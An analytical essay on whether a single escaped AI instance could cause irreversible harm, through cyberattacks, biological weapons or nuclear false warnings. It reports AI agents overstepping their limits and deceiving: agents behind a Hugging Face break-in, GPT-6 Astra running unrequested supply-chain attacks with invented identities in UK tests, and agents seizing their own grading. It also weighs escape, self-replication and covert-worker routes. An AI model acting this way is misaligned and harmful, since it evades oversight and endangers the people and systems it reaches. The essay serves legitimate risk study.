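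Governments would also need to identify the attacker. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and working out who or what was responsible emerged as a key need. In July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed its break-in four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. If a lone instance copied itself at a rate of 0.3 a day and nobody removed any copies, it would become about three or four copies in those four days.

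## Doing lasting damage through computer networks

An instance could escape, find servers and keep itself running without hurting anyone. The most obvious way for it to do serious harm is a cyberattack, which doesn't require a body or a laboratory. To count as irreversible harm, an attack would have to kill thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage that nobody could feasibly repair. No publicly known cyberattack has come close to either.

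### NotPetya, WannaCry and CrowdStrike

WannaCry, ransomware that spread in May 2017, scrambled the files on each computer it infected and demanded money to restore them. NotPetya followed a month later. Russian military intelligence hid it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and it disabled the networks of companies around the world. The worst outage of recent years was an accident in July 2024, when CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent its customers a faulty update that stopped their Windows computers from starting.

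| Event | Estimated cost | Reach | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry, 2017 | About $4 billion | Over 200,000 computers in some 150 countries | About a week for most services |
| NotPetya, 2017 | About $10 billion | Companies in more than 60 countries | Ten days to rebuild the shipping company Maersk's network; months for some other firms |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | $5.4 billion for large US companies alone | 8.5 million computers | About 99% of computers within ten days |

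These cost estimates are rough. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) puts the combined cost of WannaCry and NotPetya at more than $14 billion. The CrowdStrike figure comes from the insurer Parametrix and covers only the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft. Even so, NotPetya would have had to cost twenty times as much to reach $200 billion, and the victims repaired nearly all of the damage.

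Luck limited the damage from some past attacks. NotPetya wiped almost every copy of the directory that Maersk's network used to identify its users and machines. One copy survived in Ghana because a power cut had disconnected it, as Andy Greenberg recounts in *Sandworm* (2019). WannaCry stopped spreading on its first day because a researcher registered a web address that the program checked before infecting a machine. A language model directing the attack might have noticed and removed the check.

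The CrowdStrike outage also shows how widely a single supplier can affect computers. The faulty update was available for 78 minutes. It left customers' data intact, and recovery mostly meant deleting one file from each machine. An attacker who controlled the same update could have erased the data, and recovery would then have depended on each customer's backups.

A more recent attack, on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions in November 2026, followed the same pattern of disruption and then repair. The prime minister said AI tools appeared to have enabled it, though IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* cautions that this was not a completed forensic finding. Some services were still offline a week later, according to CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*, but the department kept paying pensions and benefits as normal.

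### Damage that might not be repaired

Deaths are the clearest exception. *Hacked to Pieces?* (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, 2023) estimates that ransomware attacks on American hospitals killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. Medicare mainly covers people over 65, so the full number is presumably higher. But even ten times as many deaths would fall short of thousands, and they would be spread over six years of separate attacks.

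A long power failure could kill many more. After Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico in 2017, some homes had no electricity for almost eleven months, and researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 excess deaths in the first six months. The hurricane also wrecked roads and buildings, so a blackout alone would have killed fewer people. The estimate still suggests that an outage lasting months could reach the minimum for irreversible harm. The blackouts hackers have caused were far shorter. In December 2015 an attack cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and staff restored it within hours by operating the equipment by hand.

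To keep the power off for months, an attacker would probably have to break equipment, which software can do. Stuxnet, a program widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed roughly 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant around 2009. In the power grid, people usually worry about large transformers, because manufacturers build them to order and may take two to four years to deliver one. Ruining a transformer through a network is much harder than switching it off, because grids have protective devices that disconnect equipment before it overheats, and some of those devices are not on any network. An attacker would also have to ruin many transformers, since engineers can route power around a few failures.

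Deleted records are lost permanently if no copy exists. In September 2025 a fire at a South Korean government data centre destroyed 858 terabytes of civil servants' files that had no backup. An attacker could have done the same damage, but the country kept functioning. Losing all records of who owns which land or money would be much worse, which is why banks and registries usually keep several copies, some of them offline. Backups do not protect against the theft of secrets, and a failure of encryption could expose far more secrets than any single theft. According to CBS News, America's National Security Agency warned in late 2026 that discoveries by AI companies, alongside advances in quantum computing, were a "significant threat" to the systems that protect key information. If a common form of encryption failed, anyone who had stored old messages protected by it could read them, and nobody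 could undo that. It is hard to judge how severe the loss would be.

Damage can also pass from one system to another. In 2026 some British meat suppliers found their fridges had warmed overnight after hackers attacked software used by supermarkets across Europe, according to The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026). Larger cascades are conceivable because water pumps and telephone networks need electricity, and engineers need telephones to restart a grid. Backup generators cover the first days, so whether a cascade kills many people depends mostly on how long it lasts.

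To do lasting harm, an instance that broke into many networks would therefore also have to cause physical damage, or destroy data along with every backup, on a scale that overwhelmed the people making repairs.

### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

The UK's AISI measures hacking ability on cyber ranges, simulated networks that an agent has to attack from start to finish. The replication benchmarks mostly lacked end-to-end tests like these. The first range, The Last Ones, imitates a 32-step attack on a company, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

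AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6. The following month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* described a later version from the same model's training that finished in 6 of 10 attempts. This version was also the first to complete Cooling Tower, which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

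| Reported | Range | Model | Completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| April 2026 | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | None |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
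| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

With ten attempts each, the rise from three successes to six could easily be chance. The December results are much harder to attribute to chance. Zero Energy is AISI's hardest range so far. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route in. AISI gave the agents the goal of taking administrative control of the research part of a fictional company's network, and they had to work out everything else. They formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. Twelve successes in twelve attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%, which would still be high.

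Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model use, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. An escaped instance would have to find its own computing power, but the low cost suggests that one such break-in needs little of it.

### What the ranges leave out

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower had no defenders, and setting off an alarm had no consequences for the agent. AISI also started the agent inside the network. Zero Energy was meant to be harder, and its computers ran automated protection, but nobody was there to respond. A set-up mistake let the agents reach internal systems without the hacking that should have been required first. One of Windows' stronger defences was switched off for technical reasons, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. The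 network was also small, had no real users, and used none of the cloud services on which most organisations now depend.

The range's lack of defenders probably matters most. Suppose a security team has a 10% chance each hour of noticing an intruder and throwing it out (an invented figure). An attack lasting 15.4 hours would then have about a 20% chance of success (0.9^15.4), and one lasting 42.6 hours only about 1%. Both Astra models solved the range every time, but against this team the faster one would be almost twenty times as likely to finish. A stealthier agent would do better, but the models had no reason to be stealthy.

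Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that advises on cyber defence, therefore warned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* also quotes him as saying that it is not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. Help Net Security reports that he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own.

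There is a further gap between these results and irreversible harm. The goal in Zero Energy was to recover one administrator's credential, which damages nothing. Cooling Tower is the only one of these ranges that involves industrial equipment, and in April Mythos Preview never reached the industrial part because it got stuck in the ordinary office computers. The newer checkpoint's three successes show that a model can finish a simulated attack of this kind. But real plants vary widely and often run on old, specialised machinery, so an attacker would need to understand a particular plant to damage it. A seven-step simulation provides little evidence about whether a model could do that.

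### OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels for cyber ability, High and Critical. A model is Critical if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems and develop working attacks on them. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new strategies for complete attacks on hardened targets when given only a general goal. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold.

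The evidence was mostly about finding and exploiting flaws. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 newer flaws in V8, part of Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws while taking it. With experts assessing it, Astra also built a complete attack on a hardened browser, which took control of the computer when somebody opened a web page. Another attack it built gave an ordinary user full control of a hardened operating system.

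These are serious abilities, since almost everyone uses a browser, but it is debatable whether they extend to "many" critical systems. The security company Irregular tested Astra on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, its report, says Astra found new flaws in widely used software and mobile systems, but failed most of the medium and hard challenges and all of the hardest ones. OpenAI's tests did not include a power station. The Critical level therefore describes a very good hacker, and whether such a hacker could cause a months-long blackout is still a matter of argument.

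OpenAI names the model itself as a possible source of harm, separately from people who misuse it. After the Hugging Face break-in, it tested this risk by setting up simulated traps to see whether a model given very hard or impossible tasks would attack the systems around it. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of the tests and Astra in none.

AISI got a much less reassuring result. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that, in simulation, a pre-release Astra with its cyber classifiers switched off carried out an attack that nobody had asked for, on targets outside its task, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. A supply-chain attack tampers with software at its source, so that everyone who installs it receives the tampered version. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks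 Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that the agents targeted the volunteers who maintain free software, and that some invented false identities. Socket, a security vendor, complains that OpenAI left these findings out of its launch announcement, although they were in the longer document published with it.

The two sets of tests need not conflict. OpenAI's traps offered a way to cheat on a task, and the company had trained Astra with the Hugging Face break-in in mind. AISI's test may have presented an opportunity to misbehave that this training did not cover. The 29.2% figure also counts only completed attacks, so it depends on both how often a model tries and how often it succeeds. If both models had tried in 30% of runs, and Sol had finished one attempt in five while Astra finished nearly all of them, the results would have been about 6% and 29%. Astra could therefore be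 no more likely than Sol to go out of scope and still be far more dangerous when it does. The type of attack also matters, because NotPetya began the same way.

### The argument about critical infrastructure

Dubber and Lazar make the most direct case that an autonomous hacking agent could cause a catastrophe. They write about agents that armed forces would build to plan and carry out cyberattacks, and think researchers have overlooked such agents by concentrating on superintelligence or physical weapons. Their argument has roughly four steps.

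1. AI tools can already do nearly every stage of a cyberattack, so a fully autonomous agent is mainly a problem of joining the parts together.
2. States will aim such agents at electricity, fuel and water, because threatening these gives them leverage over an enemy, and will rush them into service before testing them properly.
3. Unlike a tank or a drone, software needs no fuel or ammunition, and it can copy itself across the world, repair its losses and survive attempts to remove it.
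4. An agent that escaped control could therefore go on attacking the services that keep people alive, and nobody could be sure of having got rid of it.

The first step has held up well. In 2025, Dubber and Lazar identified the last stage, in which the attacker decides what to do and does it, as the weakest link. Since then, agents given only a goal have attacked whole simulated networks.

Their second step concerns agents that states design for this purpose. Unlike an escaped commercial agent, an escaped military agent might already be directed at power stations and have any secret access the military had gained to an enemy's grid, so it could do much more than its general ability would suggest. There is no public evidence that anyone has deployed such an agent.

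The third step is the weakest. A language model doesn't need ammunition, but it does need expensive processors and a lot of electricity, and an agent that blacked out a region would cut off any of its copies running there. Dubber and Lazar accept that splitting a model among distant machines makes it slow, and call this an engineering hurdle. They answer the objection that defenders would notice such large files moving by saying that thieves have taken hundreds of gigabytes from well-resourced companies without being detected in time. That is a fair answer about moving the files, but it doesn't address running them. They also concede that a lone model in one data centre is fragile, so the catastrophe they describe depends on the instance first spreading faster than defenders can remove it.

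The fourth step goes rather quickly from persistence to disaster. Dubber and Lazar point out that WannaCry and NotPetya did their damage without being able to adapt, and a program that could would presumably do more. But the victims of those attacks recovered. To do irreversible harm, an agent that was hard to remove would also have to keep breaking things faster than people could repair them, even as owners disconnected their networks and went back to manual control. Dubber and Lazar recommend that utilities prepare for this with hand-operated controls and offline copies of important records. Places that can no longer run anything by hand are at greater risk than Ukraine was in 2015.

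### What defenders have in their favour

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws and repair them first. OpenAI is gradually giving defenders wider access to Astra's hacking abilities and reporting the flaws it found. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview dangerous enough to start an effort worth over $100 million to secure critical software, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

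Finding a flaw helps only if people install the patch. WannaCry used a flaw for which Microsoft had published a patch two months earlier. ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had* cites an NCSC finding that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, such as phishing or the misuse of a valid account. The NCSC now tells organisations to patch flaws within hours. It received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

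Defenders have another advantage against irreversible harm in particular. People often say that an attacker has to succeed only once while a defender has to succeed every time. This is true of stealing a file, but a blackout that lasts for months would require many successes close together, because otherwise neighbouring companies would send power, engineers and spare parts. Suppose an attacker must disable at least 15 of 20 power companies at once, and succeeds against each with probability p. If the attempts are independent, the chance of reaching 15 is

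P = Σ C(20, j) pʲ (1 − p)²⁰⁻ʲ, summed from j = 15 to 20,

where C(20, j) is the number of ways to choose j companies out of 20.

| Chance against each company | Chance of disabling at least 15 of 20 |
|---|---|
| 30% | About 1 in 23,000 |
| 50% | 2% |
| 80% | 80% |
| 90% | 99% |

An attacker who is merely good almost always fails, but the protection disappears quickly as p rises. This protection also depends on the companies being different from each other. If all 20 use the same vulnerable product, one attack may work on all of them, much as CrowdStrike's faulty update hit companies that had little else in common. The chance at the top of the table then rises from 1 in 23,000 to closer to 30%.

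The attacker could break into different networks on different days. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median speed, one instance could work through 20 networks like Zero Energy in about 13 days and then wait, but the longer it waited, the more likely it would be to be discovered. If each of 15 hidden footholds had a 2% chance of discovery per month, the chance of keeping all of them secret for six months would be 0.98⁹⁰, or about 16%, and a single discovery could lead defenders to the others.

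How long defenders can keep the best models to themselves also matters. AISI found that a recent open-weight model trailed the frontier in hacking by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for those released in 2025. Haigh expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027, after which an instance could have this level of skill without stealing any weights. A few months may be enough to repair a browser, but it is far too short to replace the control systems of an electricity network, some of which predate any plan to connect them to the internet.

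## Doing lasting damage with biological or other weapons

A hacker trying to keep the power off for months would have to break into many companies and keep succeeding while engineers made repairs. An engineered pandemic would need far fewer successes, because an infection spreads without further help from whoever released it. If each case infects two more people and each round of infection takes five days, one case leads to about a million new cases in the round 100 days later. Nobody can undo the release, and the deaths are permanent even if people eventually contain the outbreak.

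Chemical weapons lack this property. They harm only the people they reach, so killing thousands takes a large quantity or a very effective release.

Biological and other weapons are physical objects, which makes this the hardest route for software acting alone. Someone or something has to obtain the materials, handle them and notice when the work has gone wrong. People have failed at this with far more advantages than an escaped instance would have. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with trained scientists, plenty of money and its own buildings, tried for years to make biological weapons and is not known to have killed anybody with them. Its chemical attack on the Tokyo underground in 1995 killed 14 people.

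An AI system could get round its lack of hands in three ways, and each sets a different capability threshold.

| Threshold | What the AI system does | Who handles the materials | Does the instance act alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping | Advises someone who wants to do harm | That person | No |
| Directing | Gives work to people who do not know its purpose | The workers | Yes |
| Automating | Has machines do all the work | Nobody | Yes |

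Most published thresholds concern an AI's ability to help people develop or use these weapons. Karnofsky's two tripwires are the ability to advise a non-expert and the ability to make a moderately resourced state programme far more dangerous. He assumes an AI deals with the world as a remote worker would, through conversation, code and the internet. A model could cross both tripwires without having any way to make anything itself.

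### Helping someone who wants to do harm

The best evidence on how much AI helps novices with laboratory work comes from a randomised trial in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. The participants attempted five tasks that used a harmless virus and together resembled the work of producing a virus. Half of them could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Nobody taught either group how to do the work.

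Three of the tasks formed the core sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed it (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without AI (6.6%). The groups differed by one person, so the result mainly shows that novices found the work very hard.

Hong and colleagues then pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This interval is consistent with no benefit, but the group with AI was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, which makes a modest benefit more plausible than none.

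The trial was too small to reliably detect an effect at the success rates it found. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core sequence, but at the actual rates they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The participants may also have got less out of the models than an expert would, since novices often can't tell when an answer is wrong. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. But the trial also made the work easier than it would be in real life, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, and never required anyone to join the steps into one continuous project.

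AI seems to help much more with the parts of biology that people do on a computer. In a February 2026 study of such tasks, mentioned in Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and others found that novices with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The gap between that result and Hong's is roughly what one would expect if practical skill were the main obstacle. Brent and McKelvey (2025) dispute this in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, arguing that safety assessments rely too heavily on lack of hands-on know-how to stop attackers and may create a false sense of security. One of their cases is a lone extremist who succeeded at complex chemical work, which shows that the obstacle can be overcome, but a trial is better evidence of how often that happens.

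The models in the trial are now more than a year old, and no comparable trial of 2026 models has appeared. The main public evidence about 2026 models is their developers' own judgements. Anthropic uses two capability levels. A CB-1 model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. A CB-2 model could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons of these kinds. In July 2026, Anthropic treated Opus 5 as CB-1 but not CB-2. It reached the same judgement about Mythos 5.1 in September, but said it held this view "with some uncertainty". It also treats the later Sonnet 5.5 as CB-1.

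The margin below CB-2 may be thin. In June, Anthropic called its decision on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and thought that the model without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The company had also reworded the threshold. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, CB-2 used to concern help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and now concerns whether a model could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. This seems to be a higher bar, though Anthropic calls it a clarification, and Mythos 5 might have met the threshold under the old wording.

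People try to get this kind of help. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported in September that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported weapons development.

Evidence that AI helps people do this work doesn't show that an instance could do it alone. In the trial, the person did the physical work, observed the results and persisted, and the researchers supplied nearly everything else. An uplift of 1.4 multiplies whatever chance of success that person already had. An instance with nobody to do the physical work starts with no chance, so no multiplier would help. The same applies to CB-1 and CB-2, which describe what a model knows and how well it can advise. An instance would need both that knowledge and a way to use it.

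### Directing people who do not know the purpose

An instance that paid contractors under a pretext would still be acting alone. Whether it could keep up the pretext throughout a weapons project depends partly on how persuasive it is, and AI systems are now very persuasive in text.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed nearly 19,000 conversations in which an AI system or a human tried to change someone's mind. The humans included the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters raised agreement with a political position by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI raised it by 4.6 points more. The AI remained more persuasive even after the debaters were coached with it. The debaters tied with the AI only when it was limited to human typing speed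 and message length.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the number of claims it makes. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when it was slowed down. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. How strongly people felt their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false. This may be the study's most useful finding for an instance that has to maintain a cover story.

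In the last experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, while talking to a professional canvasser raised it by less than 7 pence. The AI's effect was more than three times as large, though the difference was under 15 pence.

Persuading someone in this way is very different from recruiting them. The participants had volunteered for a study, the conversations lasted about a quarter of an hour, and the AI asked for something cheap, legal and kind. A worker on a weapons project would have to do exacting work for weeks, follow instructions closely and accept the explanation each time something looked odd. The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its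 effect on donations was undetectable after four and a half months.

An unwitting worker may in one respect be easier to recruit than these numbers suggest, because the worker only has to accept a wage and a plausible reason, as people do every day, rather than change a political opinion. The study did not test this, and it would be hard to test realistically without deceiving people about dangerous work.

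A trained biologist could do the work for the instance but would be much more likely than a novice to recognise it. Only about one in twenty of the novices in Hong's study completed the core sequence with AI advice, even though they knew what they were trying to produce. The instance would also have to supervise work it could not see, using reports from people who did not know which details mattered.

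Each additional helper is another person who might become suspicious. If ten people were involved and each had a 10% chance (an invented figure) of realizing something was wrong and reporting it, all ten would stay quiet about 35% of the time. If each had a 20% chance, all ten would stay quiet about 11% of the time. In the British cyber evaluation, a single careful software maintainer stopped an agent that had invented several identities.

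Laboratories and sellers of biological materials also have checks. These were designed to stop human attackers, but order screening works the same way when the buyer is an innocent contractor working for an AI. *Silicon meets DNA* reports RAND's view that no single safeguard is enough, and that screening must be combined with restricted access, detection of misuse, and deterrence. According to the same article, the UK has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic.

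### Working with no person involved

If machines could do every physical step, an instance would not need to fool any workers. No public case comes close to this. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, from October 2026, finds no public evidence that an AI agent has started its own biological weapons project, obtained materials, run unsupervised experiments to make a dangerous organism, or released one.

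AI systems increasingly direct legitimate research, but in two examples from 2025 people still carried out the experiments. In a *Nature* paper, Kyle Swanson and colleagues at Stanford described a "Virtual Lab" of AI agents that designed 92 small proteins intended to block a known virus. The human researcher wrote only about 1% of the words in the agents' discussions, but people made and tested the proteins. Robin, a system presented by the research organisation FutureHouse, proposed a treatment for an eye disease, planned the experiments and analysed the results, while people did all of the laboratory work.

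OpenAI went further in February 2026 by connecting GPT-5 to a biotechnology company's robotic laboratory. Over six rounds, the model designed more than 36,000 small reactions, using the measurements it received to adjust its next designs, and cut the cost of making a protein by about 40%. People still prepared and loaded the materials, maintained the equipment and improved the procedures. The robots repeated one standard kind of reaction in a laboratory that people had set up for it, while developing a weapon would involve many different kinds of work, including fixing whatever went wrong.

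Designing viruses has advanced faster than the physical work of making them. *Silicon meets DNA* describes research at Stanford and the Arc Institute in which AI helped write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked. But War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, written by a researcher in AI-assisted bioengineering, points out that AI design tools don't let anyone make a virus without essential physical supplies.

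The owner of an automated laboratory can also see what it is doing. An instance that ordered work under a false name would have to deceive the staff, so it would again depend on unwitting helpers. One that hacked the laboratory's controls would be limited to the materials people had loaded and the tasks they had set the machines up to do, and it would have to finish before anyone noticed. General-purpose robots that could fetch supplies, clean up spills and repair each other would remove much of this protection. Until such robots exist, only parts of an experiment can run without people, not a whole project.

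### RAND's search for a route to extinction

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considers the most extreme version of this threat, human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who worked on it with an engineer and a mathematician, describes their approach in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it by examining nuclear war, disease and climate change. They assumed that the AI would try to kill everyone and asked only whether it could succeed.

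| Route | Could it cause extinction? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | No plausible way found | People are too numerous and too spread out |
| Engineered disease | Not ruled out | Reaching communities that isolate themselves |
| Deliberate heating of the climate | Yes, in principle | Making huge quantities of gas in secret |

Even if an AI launched all the world's warheads, which number more than 12,000, Vermeer expects that some people would survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave over 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The team thought that a combination of diseases could come close to killing everyone it reached, but the AI would then have to find and kill anyone who had hidden.

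The climate route came closest to disproving the hypothesis. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for centuries, and a few hundred million tonnes of them could make the planet uninhabitable. That is less than the weight of plastic made each year, but it would be hard to produce unnoticed. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team admitted it was unclear how AI would be instrumental in this.

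RAND concluded that an AI would need four things, and that the attempt would fail if any one were missing:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade or deceive people while avoiding detection
- the ability to keep running with no humans to maintain it

The team thought someone could plausibly build such an AI, perhaps by accident, but that none of the three scenarios could happen unintentionally.

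The hypothesis was rather easy to defend, because "conclusively" sets a high standard and the team looked at only three routes. A more important limitation here is that extinction is a much higher bar than irreversible harm. An AI that killed ten million people wouldn't have to track down survivors, and the power stations and data centres it depended on might well stay open, so it could do without the last ability on the list. It wouldn't need to aim for extinction either, since it might cause the deaths in pursuit of something else. It would still need physical control and the ability to deceive people, and the evidence on unwitting workers and automated laboratories concerns those abilities.

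### Nuclear weapons that already exist

Nuclear weapons are an exception to the problem of handling physical materials, because governments have already built them and trained crews stand ready to fire them. An instance would only have to set one off. A single warhead on a large city would easily meet the minimum for irreversible harm, so RAND's finding that nuclear war would probably leave survivors is not very reassuring.

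According to The Sociable, RAND considered three nuclear scenarios. In the first, a government could deliberately give AI a role in nuclear decisions. In the second, an AI could deceive the people who make those decisions, either with false reports about an enemy's intentions or with false technical signals. In the third, an AI could take control of the weapons without permission. RAND considered this last scenario in a future where AI had entered the decision chain and safeguards were weak.

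Taking control of nuclear weapons looks the least likely of the three. Nuclear states guard against unauthorised launches by their own officers, and many of the same measures would obstruct an AI. In the United States, for example, arming a weapon requires a code, launching it requires more than one person, and the most important systems are separate from the internet. No public test shows what a model could do against such defences. Agents have taken over corporate networks in AISI's tests, but those results are a poor guide to what they could do against nuclear systems.

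An instance would not need to control any weapon to cause a false warning of an attack, and such warnings have happened by accident. In November 1979, American screens showed a massive Soviet attack because someone had fed a training exercise into the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that a real attack would involve far more and reported a malfunction. To get past checks like these, an instance would have to forge matching signals in several independent systems at once, and the people reading those signals would have to believe them.

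A missile between continents takes about half an hour to arrive, which may leave a leader only minutes to decide how to respond. Forged messages or recordings could also raise tension for days beforehand, making a later technical warning more believable. Codes and isolated networks don't protect against such deception, because it targets a leader's beliefs. Hotlines between governments help only if somebody uses them and trusts the answer.

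In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Keeping to that agreement would prevent leaders from handing the decision to an AI, but it would do less to stop an AI from deceiving the people who decide. Leaders would be better protected if they also had sources of warning that did not pass through the same software, and more than a few minutes to compare them.

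## Whether one instance is enough

No experiment has followed a single instance from a developer's servers to irreversible harm, so any answer to whether one could be enough rests partly on argument. The answer depends on how the abilities combine and on whether an instance that used them all would still count as a single instance.

### The argument in five premises

Someone who thinks that one instance could be enough needs something like the following to be true:

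1. Among the many instances that companies run, at least one will make a serious and lasting attempt to act outside human control.
2. It can get free of its developer, or hide inside the developer's own systems.
3. It can sustain itself by finding money, processors and accounts.
4. It can make copies faster than defenders remove them.
5. It can turn what it has gained into irreversible harm before humans and other AI systems respond.

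Multiplying the chances of several steps tends to produce a small number. If the chance of an attempt is 90%, and the later steps have chances of 20%, 30%, 20% and 10% (all invented figures), the chance of the whole chain is about 0.1%. Joe Carlsmith used the same method in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). The probabilities he gave his six premises multiplied to about 5% by 2070, an estimate he later raised to more than 10%.

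The abilities in the chain also tend to improve together, because a more capable model would be better at hiding, earning money, copying itself and attacking. Doubling the chance of each of the four later steps multiplies the total by sixteen, to about 1.7%, so a chain that looks very unlikely for one generation of models may look much more likely for the next.

Some harms also need fewer steps. An instance that could do its damage within an hour, for example by tampering with a widely used software update, could do it from the developer's own machines, without money or copies of itself. Escape, income and growth matter for harms that take longer than the operators need to notice and react.

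### A motive that lasts

The usual objection to the premise about trying is that the agents in the 2026 incidents were trying to finish their tasks, not to gain freedom or power. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training chatbots on human feedback and joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026, partly agrees. That November he gave the Hinton Lectures, three public talks in Toronto, and he and Wiblin published the text with a summary. According to the summary, the Hugging Face break-in followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover, and the main differences were that the agents did not see humans as obstacles to overcome and did not aim to take over completely.

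Those are large omissions. An agent that leaves its sandbox to cheat on a test has no obvious reason to rent a server once the test is over. To spend months earning money and copying itself, it would need a goal that outlasts the task.

In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Zvi Mowshowitz suggests that an agent's best option on a hard enough task may be to take over the grading. It would then have a reason to stop people from discovering or reversing this, and might compromise the whole company to do so. He finds it plausible that this could escalate into an attempt to take over the world, but he suspects that many people do not believe it and calls it a key crux. He adds that the process could end early if the agent got its reward and lost interest, if it decided that going further was too risky, or if people noticed in time. On his account, the agent need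 not start with an ambitious goal, but it must still care about its score after the run has ended.

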